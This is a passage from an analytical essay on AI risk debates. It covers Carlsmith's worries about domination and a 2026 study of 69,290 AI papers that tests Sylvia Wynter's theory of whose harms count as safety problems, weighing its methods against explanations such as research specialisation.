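Joe Carlsmith, who has defended the AI risk argument, discusses the worry about domination at length in his 2024 essay series, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*. In the first essay he recommends some gentleness towards AI systems, since they may be a new kind of being with interests of their own. He also tells the story of Timothy Treadwell, who lived among grizzly bears in Alaska and loved them until one killed him. Treadwell's affection did not make the bears safe, but the danger was no reason to treat them cruelly.

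In later essays, Carlsmith uses the Chinese terms *yin* and *yang* for a receptive attitude to the world and a controlling one. Chinese tradition associates yin with femininity and yang with masculinity, so he is discussing much the same contrast as DAME. He thinks that some people who write about AI risk are too yang, because they distrust any powerful agent whose values differ from their own and so want to control the future.

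Carlsmith sees that this reasoning also applies to people. If a small difference in values makes a superintelligence too dangerous to trust with power, it might also make your neighbour too dangerous, and you would have a reason to seize power before he did. That would be the kind of domination the critics object to. Carlsmith looks for an alternative in the ways people already live with those who have different values, such as tolerance, respect for boundaries and sharing power.

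This is a serious effects objection to some responses to AI risk, from someone who accepts much of the case for worrying. It doesn't make premise 4 false, but it gives a reason to distinguish between stopping an AI system from seizing power and using AI to impose one group's values on everybody. A developer who prevents an agent from breaking into other people's computers limits the agent's power over them. A government that used an obedient superintelligence to rule the world would have solved the problem of controlling AI but would still dominate everyone else.

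## A test of Sylvia Wynter's theory on 69,290 AI papers (2026)

Carlsmith worried that fear of AI could give one group a reason to impose its values on everyone else. The theorist Sylvia Wynter argued in 2003 that something similar had happened long before computers, because the modern West treats one kind of person as the model for all humans. Mírian Silva, of the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro, of the Data & Society Research Institute, applied her theory to AI research in *Whose Safety?* (November 2026). They predicted what papers on AI safety would leave out, said which results would contradict them, and tested the predictions on 69,290 AI papers. Syed Mustafa Ali had also drawn on Wynter, but few of his claims could be tested this way.

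### One person as the model for everyone

As Silva and Oduro present her theory, Wynter calls this model "Man", who is white, Western, middle-class and rational. She says he is "overrepresented", meaning that people mistake his interests for humanity's. Christian societies had defined humans by contrast with God and the supernatural. When Europeans began to define humans in secular terms, they needed a new contrast and found it in people they classed as less than human, above all Black and Indigenous people. That ranking helped to justify slavery and colonial rule.

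A standard can favour one kind of person without mentioning anyone. If a carmaker tests its seat belts only on dummies the size of an average man, small women will get hurt more often, even if the carmaker wants to protect all drivers.

Silva and Oduro think the boundaries of "AI safety" determine "whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as bias". They quote Geoffrey Hinton telling Rolling Stone that machines replacing people as the "apex intelligence" was a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination. Max Tegmark, asked about dangers such as biometric surveillance, said that once everyone is extinct, the other issues "cease to even matter". That is true, but it doesn't show how to divide effort while extinction is only a possibility.

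The paper's evidence from company policies is better. Leading AI companies publish frameworks listing the model abilities that would oblige them to act. Most set thresholds for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, for hacking and for loss of control, but most have no threshold for a model that systematically puts Black people at a disadvantage in housing, jobs or the courts. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. NVIDIA's framework requires an independent ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale".

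Silva and Oduro also rely on Gebru and Torres's claim that the field descends from eugenics, but their counts would mean the same without it.

### Three expectations

*Whose Safety?* derives an expectation from Wynter for each of three topics:

- **Where papers appear.** As safety research grows, research on racial harm will stay out of the conferences where safety researchers publish. The expectation fails if such research rises at machine learning and language conferences alongside safety.
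- **What counts as evidence.** Safety researchers will rely on measurements of models. The expectation fails if they use evidence from people, audits and systems in actual use about as often as ethics researchers do.
- **What people call the harm.** Researchers will describe racial harm as bias and not as a safety problem, even when a safety measure causes it. The expectation fails if they describe it in safety terms.

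To test these, Silva and Oduro gathered the main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing and three AI ethics. Of the papers, 69,290 had usable abstracts. A language model read each title and abstract and assigned the paper to ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or everything else.

A newer version of the model then read the 8,374 ethics and safety papers again with more detailed instructions. It discarded papers in which ethics or safety was a side issue, leaving 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. For these, it recorded the methods, evidence, harms and communities mentioned.

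The researchers checked the labels by running samples through a model from another developer. The two models' labels matched almost perfectly on whether a paper named Black communities (0.91, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), but much less on whether ethics or safety was a real goal of the paper (0.46). One of the researchers then judged 131 disagreements and chose the study's original label in 96 of them.

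That is a reasonable amount of checking, though it can't catch papers that both models misclassified. The models also processed only titles and abstracts, so a safety paper that discusses race only in its body counts as one that doesn't mention it.

### Where the papers on race are

Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), slightly more than the 1,213 on ethics. Ethics papers that dealt substantially with race also increased, from 17 to 69, but remained between 5% and 7% of ethics research. Silva and Oduro found 254 race-focused papers across the six years, more than half of them at the three ethics conferences.

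| Conferences | All papers | Race-focused papers | Race-focused per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning (4) | 52,977 | 30 | 0.6 |
| Language processing (3) | 14,605 | 85 | 5.8 |
| AI ethics (3) | 1,708 | 139 | 81.4 |

They conclude that the first expectation holds. The evidence is strong for machine learning conferences, where most safety research appears. But they group these with the language conferences as "mainstream", and the language conferences published 21% of all the papers and a third of the race-focused ones, so research on race is not excluded from them. The expectation was also about change over time, while the comparison between conferences pools all six years. A yearly count for the machine learning and language conferences alone would test this more directly.

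The data clearly support the second expectation. About 94% of safety papers rely on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers. Only 1.1% of safety papers use data from human participants, compared with 9.8% of ethics papers, and 0.4% use audits, compared with 4.9%. Of the 77 papers that name Black or African-diaspora communities, 21% use data from participants and 14% use audits. If safety researchers rarely collect such evidence, they are unlikely to discover this kind of harm themselves.

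On the third expectation, eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a data set. Of the other two, one presents a method for interpreting image generators that can also analyse bias, and the other draws on Indigenous thought to discuss control of AGI. No safety paper names Black communities in its abstract. Among 91 papers that evaluate models for harm and trustworthiness, none makes race a substantial subject, even though the topic by definition includes unfair outputs.

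Silva and Oduro also recorded how the abstracts of the 254 race-focused papers describe harm. Of these, 245 use only the language of ethics, such as "bias" or "fairness". Three use the language of safety, with or without ethics terms, and six use neither.

The paper's most telling examples are safety measures that do harm. Several papers found that hate-speech classifiers, alignment training and methods for removing toxic language harm racialised users, especially speakers of African American English. The researchers presented these results as ethics research. But a filter that deletes a harmless message because of its dialect has failed at its intended job, so it is odd that so few people call this a safety failure.

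### What the definitions decided in advance

The language model was instructed to put research on social bias in language models in the ethics class, unless a paper treated bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that "race research is classified as ethics" is partly true because of these instructions. They answer that three of their measures do not depend on the ethics class: how often safety papers mention race, the vocabulary of abstracts, and where the papers appear.

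The first measure, how many safety papers mention race, does depend on how papers are sorted into safety and ethics. Suppose a paper shows that a chatbot refuses harmless requests when they are in African American English. The instructions would probably classify it as ethics, so it would not be added to the eight safety papers that mention race.

The measures of vocabulary and place are much better, because a paper's words and conference stay the same however anyone sorts it. They still aren't completely independent of the sorting, because the model that judged the vocabulary had access to each paper's class, which may have influenced borderline cases. The model also coded race only in ethics and safety papers, so a study of speech recognition errors among Black speakers that was sorted under "reliability" is missing from the 254.

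The model counted 11% of safety papers as mentioning harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers. The gap is not as bad for safety researchers as it sounds, because the model was instructed not to count catastrophic risk by itself. An abstract about the risk of AI killing everyone would not, for that reason alone, count as mentioning harm to people.

Definitions of AI safety vary so much that the choice of definition can reverse the main result. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends the view that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harms that AI systems cause. On that definition, practically all the ethics papers are also safety papers, and the number of safety papers naming Black communities rises from zero to 77.

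Silva and Oduro chose a narrow definition of safety because it matches the one in the companies' frameworks. That choice helps show what the narrow definition leaves out, but it makes their results weaker evidence of what safety researchers care about. They compared their labels with those in Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), which used a broader definition. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva and Oduro's model put only 27% in the safety class and almost 10% under ethics.

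### Division of labour

Safety researchers might care about race but leave it to colleagues who know more about it, as heart surgeons leave broken legs to other specialists. If so, the two groups would publish in different places, use methods suited to their subjects and describe harm in different words, which is what Silva and Oduro found. A researcher studying how a neural network stores facts, for example, has no obvious reason to interview people or audit a bank.

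Silva and Oduro's results therefore fit Wynter's theory but are almost as likely without it. To favour the theory, they would need a result that specialisation doesn't predict. They claim that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on whose harm is at stake and not on how severe it is, which would be such a result, but they recorded no measure of severity.

A better test would compare harms of similar severity that fall on different people. If safety researchers wrote about AI fraud against wealthy bank customers and left equally costly lending discrimination to ethics researchers, Wynter's theory would explain the difference much better than specialisation. Somebody could attempt this with the existing data, which include a language model's description, in up to ten words, of the harm each paper discusses.

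The absence of Black communities from the abstracts is also ambiguous because many safety papers name no group at all. A defender of Wynter could say that Man is taken to stand for everybody and so never needs to be named. But an abstract about a danger that really threatened everybody would also name no group.

Specialisation is a poor excuse for ignoring harm that a safety measure causes. People who build a filter are responsible for finding out whom it silences, and they can't leave that to another research community. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, warn that when one group handles fairness and another handles alignment, problems that belong to both can go unnoticed. They recommend systematic studies of how safeguards from the two fields interact and who suffers when they conflict.

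### How separate the two fields are

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured how much the ethics and safety fields engage with each other. They classed 95.4% of 3,555 papers as disengaged, meaning the paper neither discusses the other field's positions in any depth nor connects the two fields' concerns. About 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never refer to the other field.

Ethics papers don't discuss safety more often than safety papers discuss ethics, though they should if safety researchers were simply excluding everyone else's concerns. When ethics researchers do discuss safety, they are more likely to reject its approach outright than safety researchers are to reject theirs. Ethics researchers may have good reasons for this, and counting references cannot show which field has more money or more influence over governments.

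A language model also scored these papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of them themselves and at first agreed with the model only moderately (0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, on the same kind of scale as before). Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own judgements. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it means the final agreement isn't an independent check of the model's scores.

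Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, using keywords to label papers and authors as safety, ethics or mixed. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one field. But among authors with at least two papers, the only ones included in this analysis, 51% are mixed, meaning their work matches keywords from both fields.

This favours specialisation over Wynter's theory, at least a little. A researcher who publishes on fairness one year and interpretability the next might mention race only in the fairness paper, and Silva and Oduro's method would count the other as a safety paper that ignores race. However, the keywords are so broad that a researcher can be classed as mixed because of one paper that mentions both "jailbreaking" and "misinformation", without having worked seriously in either field.

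Roytburg and Miller also say that contact between the fields depends on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains of co-authors that link safety to ethics. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random among the same authors, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few people who write with many others, as happens in other sciences.

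The paper's better evidence of separation is the share of author pairs connected by five or fewer steps of co-authorship. That share is 16.9% for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. The divide is therefore real, but smaller than the headline figure would imply.

### Research that never reaches a conference

*Whose Safety?* reports that only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, evaluating dangerous capabilities, or biological risk. This surprised Silva and Oduro. Interpretability, testing models by attacking them, and alignment training made up 72% of the papers.

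These conferences therefore published about nine times as many race-focused papers as papers on those four subjects, which gives little support to the idea that the field puts extinction ahead of everything else. This doesn't mean researchers have neglected catastrophe, since worry about it leads many people to study interpretability.

The number is low partly because much of the relevant work is not published in conference papers. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's burdens but perhaps lost some of its strengths. Silva and Oduro's method leaves out workshops, journals and industry reports. It would also miss Carlsmith's report on power-seeking and METR's investigation of the July 2026 attack, since neither is a conference paper.

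Including this work would raise the count of 28, probably by a lot. It seems less likely to change the finding about race. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh added preprints from 35 safety laboratories and individual researchers to their collection, and still found that words about racial disparity and injustice appeared almost only in ethics papers. Their ethics papers all came from two ethics conferences, so the choice of sources also explains some of this contrast.

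The best description of the missing work is in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), for which Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues examined the AI safety community's web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. The paper begins with an imaginary student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models to reduce the danger, and spends her evenings reading safety papers on the forums. She eventually realises that the community that shaped her choices is also influencing companies, universities and governments.

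Advice and funding offer a more ordinary explanation than Wynter's for what the field studies. Students learn from their advisers which problems matter, and donors pay for work on those problems. If few advisers study racial harm, few students will, even if no one believes that Black people matter less. Wynter's defenders could answer that an old racial ranking survives this way without anyone intending it, but they would then have to show what the ranking explains that advice and funding don't.

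If ten people learned to worry about AI from the same book and the same forum, their agreement is weaker evidence than that of ten people who reached the view separately. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises Ahmed and her colleagues as finding close networks, shared jargon and heavy reliance on trust and reputation in the AI safety community, with some risk of a monoculture. *Epistemic Norms* proposes requiring researchers to publish their materials and show how they verified their results, so that outsiders can challenge the results without joining the group.

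### What would change if the critics won

Silva and Oduro make a scope objection, and they are right that the narrow definition leaves out serious harm. Their findings do not affect premises 1 to 5. Even if all 2,182 safety papers had discussed anti-Black racism, training would be no better at giving systems the goals their makers intend, and power would be just as useful to a machine. The small number of papers on control and scheming reflects only what these conferences published, so it does not show that the danger is small.

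The definition still has practical consequences. A company that finds a dangerous hacking ability in its model may have to delay the release under its own framework. If it finds that the same model rejects qualified Black applicants, most frameworks do not require it to act, although discrimination law might. A company could add a threshold for discrimination and keep the one for hacking. That is a more modest demand than replacing the West's idea of the human, and easier to act on.

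In *AI safety on whose terms?*, published in *Science* in July 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson called the main technical agenda inadequate. They argued that only a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it, could limit the dangers of advanced AI. They also noted that large AI companies were reportedly investing in safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing systems.

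Unlike Silva and Oduro, they don't need a theory of the human to make the case. The idea helps with catastrophic risks as well as discrimination, because stopping a dangerous system depends partly on who has the authority to switch it off and what they would lose by doing so. Lazar helped organise a meeting that November between safety researchers and people who work on fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports that safety research has since expanded, in response to criticism, into areas such as technical governance and system safety.

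Others think the field was broad all along. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers found by November 2023 and sorted the risks into eight types. The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when some of its training examples have the wrong labels. They argue that presenting safety as a project about extinction may put off researchers who don't share that concern, mislead the public about the field, and turn people who doubt the danger against safety measures in general.

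Their search looked for variants of "safe", "robust" or "align" together with terms for AI, so it was bound to find a broad field. It also left out the forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. Silva and Oduro wouldn't necessarily welcome a broad field, because none of the eight types is discrimination. If "AI safety" covers everything from mislabelled photographs to extinction, a company could report a large safety budget without spending any of it on racial harm or loss of control.
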